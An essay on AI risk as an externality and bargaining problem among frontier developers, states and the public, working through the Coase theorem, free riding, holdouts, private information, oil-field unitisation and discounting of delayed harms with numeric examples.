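# Collective bargaining among states and firms over shared AI risks, and the role of intermediaries

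## Shared AI risk as a bargaining problem

In collective bargaining over AI risk, companies and states try to agree on limits to a danger they share. Collective bargaining usually means negotiation between unions and employers over wages, but here the subject is safety. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models and are known as frontier developers. Their governments, above all those of the United States and China, can restrain or encourage them. Everyone else, including people not yet born, bears most of the risk but has almost no say in the decisions.

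The dangers range from criminals using a model to build weapons to AI systems escaping their operators' control. Researchers disagree, often sharply, about how likely the worst of these are. Even before that dispute is settled, a bargaining problem exists as soon as one developer's choice imposes some expected harm (the size of a loss multiplied by its probability) on someone else.

Economists would call shared AI risk an externality. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (Lü, 2025) defines an externality as an effect, often a bad one, that a private activity has on a third party, and gives the example of a smoker sitting near a non-smoker. A developer that releases a risky model early is like the smoker, because it collects the revenue while any catastrophe would fall on the whole population. It therefore has a strong incentive to set its pace by the revenue. Competition adds to this incentive.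 A company that slows down may lose its place to a rival, and an engineer who resigns in protest can be replaced, so the work could continue even if everyone involved were worried.

The traditional remedy, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920, is a tax equal to the damage. That works for factory pollution because the factory is in some government's territory. No government has authority over all AI developers, and those with authority over some of them are competing with each other. A second remedy is for the parties to negotiate an agreement.

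### What Coase argued

The idea that private deals can settle externalities comes from the economist Ronald Coase. He began *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) by pointing out that harm is reciprocal. Protecting a farmer's crops from a neighbour's cattle means the neighbour can raise fewer cattle, and the sensible course is to avoid whichever loss is greater.

In Coase's example, the third steer in the herd destroys $3 worth of crops a year. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, keeping that steer costs him $3. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, which he gives up by keeping it. The law determines who pays whom, but the steer costs him the same either way, so he keeps the same number of cattle.

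All this assumed that making a deal costs nothing, which Coase immediately called very unrealistic. The parties have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that it is being kept. The costs of doing so are called transaction costs, and a deal goes ahead only when its benefits exceed them. Where smoke bothers a large number of people, he thought government regulation might well do better than the market, though regulators also cost money and make mistakes. He wanted economists to study how institutions handle harm in practice, and his list of topics included "the work of the broker in bringing parties together".

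*The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) recounts that George Stigler coined the name "Coase theorem" later, in a 1966 textbook, where he stated the result as the equality of private and social costs under perfect competition. The negotiation argument takes up 14 of the 44 pages of Coase's article, and he wrote nothing more about it for two decades. When he returned to it at length, he played it down, calling the theorem a "stepping stone" towards the study of a world where transactions are costly in his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (Coase, 1991). Citing Coase as proof that AI companies and the public can settle matters between themselves therefore contradicts his main point.

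Economists still disagree about what the Coase theorem is. Medema counts dozens of versions, many of them inconsistent, and defends the version that rational parties who can transact at no cost will reach an efficient outcome, whoever holds the rights at the start. An outcome is efficient if no change could make one party better off without hurting another. The stronger claim that the parties will reach the *same* outcome whoever holds the rights needs extra assumptions, roughly that wealth does not change what they want.

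Four conditions matter most for bargaining over AI risk: clear rights, negligible transaction costs, knowledge of what the deal is worth to each side, and some assurance that the other side will keep its word. The rights are unclear because nobody has settled whether a developer may impose a small chance of catastrophe on the public or whether the public may refuse it. Rights also depend on governments to enforce them, so an AI system that overthrew a government would end the rights that government protected. The value of a deal is hard to know because experts cannot agree on which systems are dangerous, let alone put a price on the danger.

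### A bargain between two parties

Suppose a developer earns 100 by deploying a model now and 60 by waiting until it is safer. Deploying now causes a neighbour 70 in expected harm, and waiting causes none. If the developer has the right to deploy and nobody bargains, it deploys now.

Waiting would cost the developer 40 and save the neighbour 70, so both are better off if the neighbour pays the developer between 40 and 70 to wait. Economists call this a side payment, meaning money or another benefit that a party receives in return for its agreement. The limits follow from voluntary participation, the condition that nobody can force a party into an agreement that leaves it worse off than staying out. Under this condition, the developer would not accept less than 40 and the neighbour would not pay more than 70.

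If the neighbour instead has the right to refuse, the developer would have to buy permission, which is worth at most 40 to the developer, the difference between 100 and 60. The neighbour wants at least 70, so no sale takes place and the developer waits, as before. The table uses a payment of 55 for the case where the neighbour buys the delay.

| Who holds the right | Result | Developer | Neighbour | Total |
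|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, no bargain | Deploys now | 100 | −70 | 30 |
| Developer, neighbour pays 55 | Waits | 115 | −55 | 60 |
| Neighbour | Waits | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Bargaining does not always favour caution. If the expected harm were 30 instead of 70, the developer would deploy under either rule, because the neighbour could not offer enough to stop it under one rule and would accept 35 to permit it under the other.

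The same logic applies when the choice is how much to deploy. *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021) sets out the textbook proof. If a developer deploys at scale *h*, it gets a payoff of *a(h)* and its neighbour gets *b(h)*, both in money. A developer acting alone picks the *h* that maximises *a(h)*. If the neighbour has the right to refuse, it can sell permission to deploy at a given scale. The developer will pay at most *a(h) − a(0)*, its gain over not deploying at all, so the neighbour charges exactly that. The neighbour's total payoff is then *b(h) + a(h) − a(0)*. Since *a(0)* is fixed, the neighbour does best by choosing the *h* that maximises their combined payoff, *a(h) + b(h)*. The same *h* is chosen if the developer holds the right instead, because only the fixed term changes.

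The neighbour in this proof knows the developer's payoff exactly, but real bargainers have reason to lie about their payoffs. A developer that would accept anything over 40 may claim that waiting costs it 65, and a neighbour who would pay up to 70 may claim to fear a loss of only 50. Each hopes to get a better price, but together their claims can prevent a deal worth 30, even if negotiation itself is free.

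The theory holds up fairly well in the laboratory. Deryugina and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer in which one player had the right to choose everyone's payoffs, and the others could offer that player a share of their earnings to choose differently. When a single player held that right and everybody knew the payoffs, 89.5% of 114 decisions produced the largest possible total. The success rate was substantially lower when information was limited or two players shared control. The experimenter also enforced every contract, and states have no such enforcer.

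States have still managed to make deals of this kind. From 1931 a French state-owned potash mine dumped salt into the Rhine, which damaged farming and drinking water downstream in the Netherlands. In 1972 France, the Netherlands, Germany and Switzerland agreed to pay the mine for the profits it would lose by dumping less. The Dutch, who were the victims, paid 34% of the cost, while France paid 30%. The Netherlands at one point recalled its ambassador from Paris, but no court was involved. Deryugina and colleagues point out that an agreement like this shows only that the parties preferred it to no agreement, so nobody can tell whether a better one was available.

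### More than one developer, more than one neighbour

If a second neighbour also faces a loss of 70, either could buy the delay alone for a little over 40, but each would rather the other did. Benefiting from an agreement that others pay for is called free riding, and in a large group it can prevent the deal altogether.

Developers have a different problem with each other. Suppose two of them can each rush or wait, and leave outsiders aside. If both wait, each earns 60. If one rushes alone, it earns 100 and the other earns 20. If both rush, each earns 40. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer earns more by defecting (here, rushing) whatever the other does. It earns 100 instead of 60 if the other waits, and 40 instead of 20 if the other rushes. Both therefore rush, and each earns 40 when it could have earned 60.

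Neither a promise to wait nor legal permission to make one changes those numbers. Adam Smith complained that people of the same trade rarely meet without plotting to raise prices. Letting AI companies collude to go slower would put that habit to use, but a company in such a cartel could still gain by cheating. If the cartel did hold, its members would have higher profits and a good deal of unchecked power.

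A bargain that benefits all its parties can still make everyone else worse off. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) models deals in which AI companies pool computing power and data. Both partners gain, but they also reach deployment sooner, with less time for safety research, so expected damage rises unless something offsets it.

### The argument

The claim that the parties need help to reach an agreement can be put in six steps:

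1. **The parties are many.** One developer's decision affects every other developer, every state and the public at large.
2. **The harm is delayed.** It may arrive years after the decisions that cause it, and partly on people who took no part in them.
3. **The risk is nontransferable.** Those who bear it cannot sell it, insure against it or collect compensation afterwards, and a developer that caused a catastrophe could not pay for it.
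4. **No court enforces the deal.** States have no authority above them that can compel performance, and companies in rival states have no common one.
5. **Therefore the parties will not agree unaided.**
6. **An intermediary can supply what is missing.** An intermediary is a body or person standing between the parties that carries information, represents them, verifies, holds funds or proposes terms.

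The first premise depends on who counts as a party. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a paper about job losses rather than catastrophe, rejects bargaining among firms because each firm harms all the others and no coalition of the whole group holds together. But there are few frontier developers. Kapelko accepts that small numbers make partners easy to find and cheating easier to see, but assumes that each deal would still cost too much, because the companies would have to work out what they can offer each other, divide the intellectual property, draft the contract and build a way to check on each other. The model does not test this assumption. If the public is included, there are billions of parties.

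Step 5 does not follow logically from steps 1 to 4. The theorem gives sufficient conditions for bargaining to succeed, but bargaining can also succeed when one of them is missing, as the Rhine agreement shows. Step 5 therefore needs evidence of how badly the conditions fail for AI.

Step 6 also needs separate support. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* treats transaction costs as the real obstacle to private deals. If that is right, a go-between that lowers those costs should help a great deal. It is much less obvious what a go-between can do for people who are not born yet, or how it could arrange compensation for a loss that nobody survives.

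### The case that self-interest is enough

Such bargaining may be unnecessary, because an AI system that nobody can control would threaten its builders along with everyone else, unlike factory smoke that drifts away from the owner's house. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field.

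The two-developer game shows when this works. Suppose each decision to rush adds an expected loss of *c* to both developers, including the one that rushes. A developer that rushes alone now earns 100 − *c*, compared with 60 if both wait. If *c* is above 40, waiting is better whatever the rival does, so both wait without a contract, payment or inspector. If *c* is only 10, the prisoner's dilemma returns, however much harm rushing does to people outside the game. If *c* is between 20 and 40, each developer would prefer to be the only one that rushes.

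The bargaining problem depends heavily on whether a second reckless developer adds to the danger. If the first creates all of it, waiting no longer protects a developer whose rival has already rushed ahead. With *c* at 50, each developer then waits or rushes according to what it expects the other to do. Both would be content to wait and would mainly need assurance that the other was waiting too, which is much easier to provide than compensation or a court.

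The disagreement is therefore about how large decision-makers believe *c* to be. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that the AI race leaves all its participants worse off. The catastrophic part of that argument requires that catastrophe be likely and severe enough to outweigh even a winner-take-all prize, and that competitors take it into account when they act. The second condition is more doubtful, according to the paper, because competitors may discount the danger or trust themselves to control it. The case for self-interest depends on both conditions too. Nuclear weapons are a discouraging precedent, because states that stood to be destroyed in a nuclear war still built enormous arsenals, each because the other might do the same.

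Even a developer that greatly fears AI counts only its own losses. Fear of extinction might stop it from building a system that could kill its own staff, but gives it much less reason to hold back a model that helps a criminal group poison a city on another continent, because the victims would be strangers and the company would face a lawsuit at worst.

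## Bargaining among many parties

An agreement on AI risk would involve more than two parties, which makes agreement harder in three ways. First, negotiations take more time and money. Second, any party can stay out and leave the others to bear the burden of reducing the risk. Third, if the deal needs everyone's consent, a party can hold out for a better share or understate the deal's value to it. Easier communication helps only with the first problem.

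The effort and expense of negotiating can grow quickly with the number of parties. If every party had to settle terms separately with every other, five parties would need 10 negotiations, twelve would need 66 and two hundred would need 19,900. Diplomats avoid most of this by having all parties negotiate one draft together. Economists who doubt that large groups can bargain often assume that talks take no time, effort or money, and find that agreement can still fail.

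Parties can sometimes replace one large bargain with several small ones. Deryugina and colleagues note that a polluter could make a separate deal with each of its victims if cutting pollution had no fixed cost, if costs and damage both rose in proportion to emissions, and if the polluter could not exploit its position as the only seller. Each victim would then buy its own reduction without affecting what the others wanted to buy. They call these assumptions stringent and unrealistic. The assumptions fit AI risk badly because a developer that delays a dangerous model protects everyone at once.

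### Staying away from the table

Dixit and Olson (2000), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, objected that accounts of Coasean bargaining usually leave out the decision to take part. If bargaining is truly voluntary, each party first makes that decision on its own, and only those who join then bargain as Coase described. They analyzed this for a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it. The outcomes ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and very small transaction costs were enough to undermine the efficient outcome.

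A four-player example from Paltseva and Ellingsen's *Confining the Coase Theorem*, retold in Okada's *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract* (2018), shows the temptation. Suppose four developers have 100 each, and every 1 that any of them spends on shared safety work is worth 0.4 to each of the four. A developer acting alone spends nothing, because it would get back only 0.4 for every 1 spent. Four developers acting together get back 1.6 between them for every 1, so they should spend everything. Three acting together get back 1.2, so they should also spend everything, but two get back only 0.8 and would spend nothing.

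| Developers taking part | Each participant ends with | Each outsider ends with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 160 | no outsiders | 640 |
| Three | 120 | 220 | 580 |
| Two or fewer | 100 | 100 | 400 |

If three developers are going to take part, the fourth gets 220 by staying out and 160 by joining. None of the three would leave, because the work would stop and the developer that left would get 100 instead of 120. A deal among three is therefore stable, and it produces a total gain of 180, compared with 240 if all four joined.

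However, each developer would prefer to be the one that stays out, and the example does not determine which one will. Suppose they cannot coordinate and each joins with a probability of one half. Joining and staying out then have the same average payoff (115), so no developer can gain by changing its behavior. Fewer than three developers join 11 times out of 16, and in those cases no safety work gets done. On average the group captures only a quarter of the possible gain, even though talks are free, everyone knows all the numbers and a court would enforce any contract.

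Paltseva and Ellingsen turned this into a general result. In their model, the parties who choose to take part propose contracts and then decide which ones to sign, and a contract binds only if everyone who might pay or receive money under it has signed. The model makes agreement easier by excluding cases where the participants fail to sign something that would benefit them all. Two parties always reach an efficient outcome, but when there are more than two and participation is voluntary, sometimes no equilibrium that meets this condition is efficient. They find that public goods in particular tend to be underprovided.

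Larger groups can fail to reach an efficient deal, but they do not have to, and an inefficient deal may still be much better than none, like the deal among three developers. Okada therefore slightly overstates the result, as do Deryugina and colleagues, by describing it as showing that the Coase theorem holds only for two parties.

*Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) sets out two replies that defenders of the theorem have to Dixit and Olson. The first is that the example does not meet the theorem's assumptions, since nobody has a well-defined property right in a good from which they cannot exclude anyone. The second is that Dixit and Olson's game has efficient equilibria, and it is unclear why rational players would not coordinate on one of them.

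Ellingsen and Paltseva answer both with a story about two families on an island without electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. Buying the good cable together would leave each family 8 better off. But suppose family A refuses to contribute and waits for family B to buy a cable alone. B can shut A out, so the property rights are clear, but once the cable is in place, both gain if A pays for access.

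If they split the value of that access equally, B gets 24 − 32 + 12 = 4 from the good cable and 20 − 25 + 10 = 5 from the poor one. B therefore buys the poor one, A gets 10 instead of 8, and the two families together get 15 instead of 16. The efficient outcome is no longer an equilibrium, so better coordination would not help. An AI company could behave like family A if its rivals were paying for a shared safety tool that it expected to license later.

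This depends on what "voluntary" means. In Dixit and Olson's sense, a party can commit not to hear any offers, but then it can't make any either. Ellingsen and Paltseva think the ability to refuse offers should be uncontroversial but admit that losing the ability to make them is debatable. For example, a company that skips a meeting can usually still send a proposal.

### Coming back for the last party

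Another reply is that bargaining should continue after three developers have signed. The four developers' total is then 580, and the efficient total is 640, so they would have another 60 to share if the outsider joined. An equal split would raise the outsider from 220 to 235 and each of the others from 120 to 135. Because all four would gain, Coase's reasoning applies again.

In Okada's model of this idea, a party picked at random proposes a contract, which binds if all the others taking part accept it. After an agreement, the talks end with some small probability. Otherwise they go on to another round, in which outsiders can join and the existing contract stays in force unless everyone taking part agrees to a new one. Okada proves that if the probability of the talks ending is small enough, there is an efficient equilibrium in which everyone joins at the start. In it, they divide the gains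 according to the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula that splits the gain equally between parties of equal bargaining power.

A revised version, *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities* (Okada, 2022), adds that all parties join the agreement after a finite number of rounds unless the talks stop first. This holds for every equilibrium in which the parties do not randomize their actions and respond only to the current state of the negotiations.

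This answers Paltseva and Ellingsen, but it assumes that the parties know each other's payoffs and can write binding contracts for free. Renegotiation also rewards the party that waits. The last developer to join gets 235, whereas it would have got 160 by joining at the start. Okada's efficient equilibrium avoids this delay, but if several parties try to be last, the risk they are bargaining over remains while they wait.

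Someone also has to organise all these rounds. That work benefits every party, including those that do none of it, so parties may free ride on it as well. Okada traces this "second-order dilemma" to the sociologist Pamela Oliver and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom.

### Making everyone sign

A simpler way to stop free riding is a contract that takes effect only if all the parties sign. In the four-developer example, a developer that refuses now cancels the safety work and gets 100 instead of 220. It would get 160 by signing, so it signs.

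The contract works only if the others really would cancel it when one developer refuses. After a refusal, the remaining three can cancel the contract and get 100 each, or write a new one without the refuser and get 120 each. A developer that expects them to write the new contract will refuse.

People may be more stubborn than this calculation suggests. Okada cites a 2009 experiment in which Michael Kosfeld and colleagues let groups of four set up an institution to provide a public good. The participants were reluctant to go ahead when someone stayed out, and on average about 75% of the institutions that succeeded included everyone. This is encouraging for all-or-nothing contracts, but refusing to go ahead without a free rider does less harm in a laboratory than it would if the public good were protection from a catastrophe.

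Requiring every signature also gives every party a veto. A holdout is a party that withholds its consent to get a better share. The other three developers are no worse off than without a deal as long as each keeps 100, so a holdout could demand up to 340 of the 640 total. All four could make the same demand, and their demands would total 1,360.

Even without such tactics, unanimous agreement becomes less likely as the number of parties grows. If each party independently has a 95% chance of signing, the chance that all of them sign is 77% with five parties, 54% with twelve and only 8% with fifty. A party might fail to sign because of an election, a change of chief executive or an unrelated dispute.

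Parties can compromise by letting the contract take effect when, say, three of the four have signed. No single developer can then block it, but one can once again stay out and still benefit. If they decide in turn and in public, the first can refuse, knowing that the deal now needs all of the other three and that each of them would rather have 120 with the deal than 100 without it. The first developer then receives 220. Requiring fewer signatures makes the contract harder to block but makes free riding easier. States face the same tradeoff when they set the entry conditions of a treaty, with the added difficulty that no court will hold them to it.

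### When each party knows only its own value

The discussion so far has assumed that each party knows what the deal is worth to the others. In practice, much of this is private information, which one party knows and the others cannot check. Private information can ruin a deal even between two parties. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that some losses can be unavoidable without full information. Ellingsen and Paltseva note that economists then began to list full information among the theorem's conditions. The problem becomes much worse as the number of parties grows.

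Suppose a safety measure costs 1.5 per party and protects all of them. Each party values it at either 3 or 1, with equal probability, and only that party knows which. The average value is 2, so in a large group the measure is almost certainly worth having. Parties that value it at 1 will not pay more than 1, so the others have to pay about 2 each.

The obvious scheme is to ask each party how much it values safety. A party that claims 3 pays 2, and a party that claims 1 pays 1. The measure goes ahead if the payments cover its cost, which happens when at least half the parties claim 3. A party that does value safety at 3 gains 1 if it tells the truth and the measure goes ahead. If it claims 1, it gains 2 when the measure goes ahead, but its lower payment might stop the measure.

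With only two parties, a party gains as much on average by lying as by telling the truth. If it tells the truth, the measure certainly goes ahead and the party gains 1. If it lies, the measure goes ahead half the time, for an average gain of 1. With 100 parties, the chance that a single claim decides the outcome is about 8%. If everyone else is honest, telling the truth then gains 0.58 on average and lying gains 1, so the party lies, as does every other party in its position. All 100 claim to value safety at 1, the scheme raises 1 per head instead of 1.5, and the measure fails, although about half of the parties would gladly have paid 2.

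A cleverer scheme does not solve this. Let *H* be the chance, as any one party sees it, that the measure goes ahead if that party claims 3, and *L* the chance if that party claims 1.

1. A party that values safety at 1 will pay at most *L* on average, since the measure is worth 1 to it and goes ahead with probability *L*.
2. If such parties pay *L*, a party that values safety at 3 could imitate them and gain 3*L* − *L* = 2*L*.
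3. To keep it honest, the scheme has to leave it a gain of at least 2*L*. It will therefore pay at most 3*H* − 2*L*.
4. Half the parties are of each kind, so the scheme raises at most (3*H* − *L*)/2 per head on average.
5. The measure costs 1.5 and goes ahead with an average probability of (*H* + *L*)/2. The money covers the cost only if *H* is at least five-thirds of *L*.

Charging the low-value parties less than *L* in the first step would only reduce the total. The payments can therefore cover the cost and keep parties honest only if a single party's claim of 3 raises the chance that the measure goes ahead by at least two-thirds. That is easy between two parties, but in a large group *H* and *L* are almost equal, and the money raised falls towards 1 for every 1.5 of cost. The only way to keep the ratio of *H* to *L* high is to go ahead so rarely that one more claim of 3 makes a difference.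 When the measure does go ahead, at least five parties in eight must on average value it at 3. A group of 100 drawn at random hardly ever has that large a share.

The table shows the best any voluntary scheme could achieve in this example if the payments have to cover the cost on average and no money comes from outside.

| Parties | Chance that the measure is worth its cost | Best chance of a worthwhile measure going ahead |
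|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 94% | 71% |
| 10 | 95% | 49% |
| 20 | 99% | 31% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 1.6% |

Larger groups are less likely to reach an agreement, even though they are more likely to have something worth agreeing on. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved a general version of this for yes-or-no decisions that require everyone's consent. They assumed that each party privately knows what a yes is worth to it and that these values are independent. Under very mild conditions, the probability of an efficient yes goes to zero as the number of parties grows. They also give an example in which this happens even though everybody knows that yes is the efficient answer.

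The result would not hold if the measure cost 0.9 per head instead of 1.5. The parties could then charge everyone 0.9, and those who value safety at 1 would still gain. Nobody would need to reveal anything, and the size of the group would not matter. Private information causes the problem when an equal share of the cost would leave some parties worse off, so that others have to pay more. In AI, one such party would be a developer that thinks the danger is small and expects to win the race. The problem disappears if even that developer would accept the same limits as everyone else.

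### Why large groups cannot compensate the losers

Mailath and Postlewaite assumed independent values, which is unrealistic for people who live or work near each other. Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, allow a party to know a good deal about its neighbours, as long as it can infer almost nothing about the whole group from its own value. In their model, the parties decide how much of a change to carry out, from none to all of it, and can compensate each other. At least one type of party gains from the change and at least one loses.

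The procedure must be anonymous, so the outcome depends on how many parties report each value, not on which parties report it. It must also be consistent, which roughly means that large groups of slightly different sizes reach similar decisions. Lehrer and Neeman show that under these conditions, as the group grows, the extent of the change and the payment to each party both converge to constants that do not depend on what anyone reports.

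The proof has two main steps. First, an anonymous decision can respond only to totals, and a party can infer almost nothing about the totals from its own value, so in a very large group its report does not affect the decision. Second, honest reporting is possible only if every report brings the same payment. If some report brought a larger payment, everyone would make that report whatever their true value, because the decision would be the same.

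The group therefore cannot direct compensation to the parties that lose from the change. It would have to pay everybody, and it has no money for that. A large enough group certainly includes some losers, and under voluntary participation they can block the change, so the extent of the change shrinks to zero. The losers in Lehrer and Neeman's analysis block only changes that would hurt them. Holdouts that block a change they like, in the hope of a larger payment, would be a further problem.

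These results apply to every bargaining procedure that meets the conditions, with or without a mediator, because economists can represent any set of bargaining rules as a scheme in which the parties report their values honestly and the scheme acts on the reports. The results therefore still hold if the parties negotiate more carefully or for longer.

The conditions are easier to question. Other economists, among them Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean, showed in the 1980s that if the parties' values are even slightly correlated, a designer can give them an incentive to report honestly under almost any decision rule. The designer uses one party's report to check another's and attaches to each report a bet that only a liar would expect to lose.

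Lehrer and Neeman reply that such a scheme requires the designer to know what every kind of party believes about every other party, which is unrealistic in a large population. They concede that their own result fails if all the parties' values move together, as they would if the change either helped everyone or hurt everyone. A few AI companies that run similar tests on similar models might come closer to that case than a whole population would. If four of five such companies reported alarming results and the fifth claimed to have found none, the other four would have good reason to doubt the fifth.

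The other solution is to make the arrangement less voluntary. In the 3-or-1 example, a government could charge every party 1.5. Those who value safety at 3 would gain 1.5, those who value it at 1 would lose 0.5, and the average party would gain 0.5. Lehrer and Neeman say this violates the losers' rights. Dixit and Olson also outline a form of coercion that would restore efficiency, directed at the parties that stay away.

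In *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, Neeman (1999) found that the success of voluntary bargaining over a public good depends closely on how the law initially distributes rights, and that some distributions lead to an efficient result with little or no coercion. The 3-or-1 example suggests why. Suppose the law already requires the safety measure, at a cost of 1.5 per party, and cancelling it needs everyone's consent. Parties that value safety at 3 would each lose 1.5 from cancellation and would refuse unless someone paid them. A deal to cancel would therefore be hard to reach, and the measure, which is the better outcome, would almost certainly survive.

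When many parties bargain with private information, the starting rights can decide whether there is any safety measure at all. The law may let a developer release a model unless others stop it, or only once they agree. This default therefore matters much more than the two-party examples suggest.

### Laboratories and oil fields

Large groups have bargained more successfully in experiments than the theory suggests. In *Experimental Tests of the Coase Theorem with Large Bargaining Groups*, Hoffman and Spitzer (1986) tested Coase's result on larger groups, which often reached efficient deals. Rachel Croson reviewed this and other experiments in 2009. Deryugina and colleagues summarize her review as finding that the theorem held up with more participants, unequal or uncertain payoffs, and more complicated bargaining.

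The oil industry has been much less successful. Several companies often hold drilling rights above the same reservoir, and oil that one leaves in the ground may flow to a neighbour's well. Each company therefore pumps as fast as it can, which wastes money and can leave oil behind. The remedy, called unitisation, is to run the whole field as one operation and divide the proceeds.

In the 1980s, Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins studied attempts to agree on this. By Deryugina and colleagues' account, they found that four or five companies could negotiate an agreement, ten to twelve could agree only to ask the state to intervene, and more than twelve could not agree on anything. Libecap and Wiggins attributed that last failure to the companies having enough influence to block state intervention.

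American oil production goes back to a discovery in 1859. Lehrer and Neeman, citing the same two economists, report that as late as 1975 companies had still not completely unitised as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas. Hardly anyone disputed that unitisation was efficient. The members of the group of ten to twelve could not agree on terms themselves, but they did agree to have terms imposed on all of them.

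Oil companies bargain with less shared information than laboratory players can be given. In Hoffman and Spitzer's 1982 experiment, the players did best when they could see all the payoffs, because they could then calculate the best outcome. An oil company has to agree on a share of the field, and its fair share depends on how much oil lies under its own land. It has usually studied that land more closely than its rivals have, and it has a strong incentive to exaggerate how much oil is there. Wiggins and Libecap concluded that this kind of unequal information hampered private agreements.

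Other experimental evidence mostly supports this explanation. A 2007 statistical review of bargaining experiments by Tyler Prante and colleagues found that information and face-to-face talks made efficient outcomes more likely, while transaction costs and time limits made them less likely. However, Colin Camerer and Eric Talley's review the same year found that participants could still reach efficient deals when payoffs were private, although asymmetric information made them less willing to trade. This is consistent with the large-group theorems, because private values need not be harmful in a very small group, as the first row of the table above shows.

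Information is probably only part of the explanation. Experimenters assign people to groups and enforce their contracts, so subjects cannot easily stay away or cheat. Sessions also end within hours, whereas an oil company could refuse to talk for years. A field with fifteen companies is also likely to be larger and more varied than one with four, so the figures of five and twelve describe one industry and should not be read as general limits. Lehrer and Neeman cite Libecap's case studies of other American property reforms, in which the number of parties and uncertainty about their costs and benefits both significantly affected whether reform succeeded and how long it took.

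Outside the laboratory, deals involving many parties have sometimes succeeded. In 2002 American Electric Power bought all 90 houses in Cheshire, Ohio, after residents raised health concerns about fly ash from its coal-fired power station, and all 221 residents left. Deryugina and colleagues point out that the company solved the coordination problem itself, as a single buyer dealing with many sellers. The town's lawyers had threatened to sue, and the company paid well above market value. House prices are also fairly easy to check, and homeowners had to give up their own houses to get the money, so nobody could free-ride on a neighbour's sale.

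An AI developer is more like the oil company, because it knows better than its rivals how close it is to its next model and how much it would lose from a delay. The oil record gives some reason for hope if only a few developers matter, but people disagree about how many parties an AI agreement needs.

Some of the uncertainty about AI is shared by all parties. Nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, including the companies building the models, so no party can exploit private knowledge of that risk. This shared uncertainty is a reason to negotiate early, before each developer learns how much it would gain or lose from a limit. Similarly, two oil companies can agree to divide a field in proportion to their land before they drill, but once one of them has struck oil, it will want a larger share.

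## Risks that arrive later

Parties who negotiate early over AI will often be discussing delayed risks, whose harm comes well after the decisions that cause it. For example, a developer might publish a model this year that a criminal group learns to misuse only a decade later.

The delay before a harm arrives affects bargaining in four ways. People usually give a harm less weight the further off it is, which economists call discounting. The politicians and executives who make a deal may leave office before the harm comes, and their successors may abandon it. Some of the victims cannot negotiate because they have not been born. Finally, nobody knows for certain whether the harm will come, or when. Solving one of these problems can leave the others in place. For example, a government that cares about harms in 2060 still cannot control what the government of 2040 does.

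### What a distant harm is worth today

At a discount rate of 5% a year, a harm of 100 in 20 years counts today as 100/1.05²⁰, or about 38. One justification is that 38 invested now at 5% would grow to 100 by then, enough to pay for the damage. This reasoning suits property damage better than deaths, and economists have long disagreed about what rate to use for harm to later generations. The choice matters a lot, because the same harm counts as 82 at a rate of 1% and 15 at a rate of 10%.

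In the earlier two-party example, waiting cost the developer 40 and saved its neighbour 70. If the harm comes 20 years later, a neighbour who discounts at 5% values it at only 26 today and will not pay 40 to prevent it. At that rate, no deal is possible once the harm is more than about eleven and a half years away. This is not strictly a failure of bargaining, because the neighbour would rather keep the money and suffer the harm later. But if someone else suffers the harm, that person still loses the full 70.

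A leader who counts only the next four years, perhaps because of an election, ignores a harm in year 20 however large it is. This is worse than a high discount rate, under which a large enough catastrophe still gets attention. At a 5% annual rate, for example, a harm of 265 in 20 years counts as much as a harm of 100 today.

Because the harm from AI has no fixed date, even a leader with a short horizon gives it some weight. Suppose a harm of 100 is certain and equally likely to come in any of the next 20 years. Discounted at 5% a year, it has a value of 62 today. A leader who looks only four years ahead, and doesn't discount within that period, counts it as 20 because there is a 20% chance it comes by then. If that leader expected the harm within four years, they would count the full 100.

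### Promises that successors have to keep

Even a short-sighted leader may accept a side payment, because the money arrives now. But one side usually has to do its part first. Suppose a government offers a developer 55 to hold back a model for five years and promises to pay at the end. By then a new government may be in office, which would already have had the five years of safety and would gain nothing by paying. The developer can foresee this and refuse the offer. If the government pays in advance, the developer could take the money, appoint a new chief executive and release the model in year two.

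A political Coase theorem would imply that societies choose efficient policies regardless of who holds power, because those who gain from a better policy can compensate those who lose. Acemoglu (2003), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, objected that people with political power cannot bind themselves not to misuse it later. The state can enforce a contract between two companies, but no stronger body can force the state to keep its own promises. A ruling group may therefore hold on to power even when the country would be richer if it stepped down, because if it left in return for a pension, the new rulers could stop paying.

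This argument applies even if the same people stay in office, since they may change their minds once they have what they wanted. A change of government makes the problem worse, because the new leaders may never have wanted the deal. Laboratory evidence in *The Political Coase Theorem* broadly supports the theory. Players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit, even when this required a shift of power between them.

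A contract that a company's board signs still binds the company under the next board, because a court can enforce it. A public safety pledge usually has no such force, and a new board can rewrite it. Treaties also outlast the governments that sign them, but many allow withdrawal. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting their defences against nuclear missiles. Either could leave with six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2002.

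### People who cannot come to the table

When both sides can bargain, as in Coase's cattle example, the law determines only who pays whom. People not yet born cannot bargain, so for risks that reach them the law also determines the outcome. If developers may release models freely, someone born in 2050 cannot pay them to wait. Requiring permission from everyone a model might harm would keep even a nearly harmless model unreleased, because future people could not give permission.

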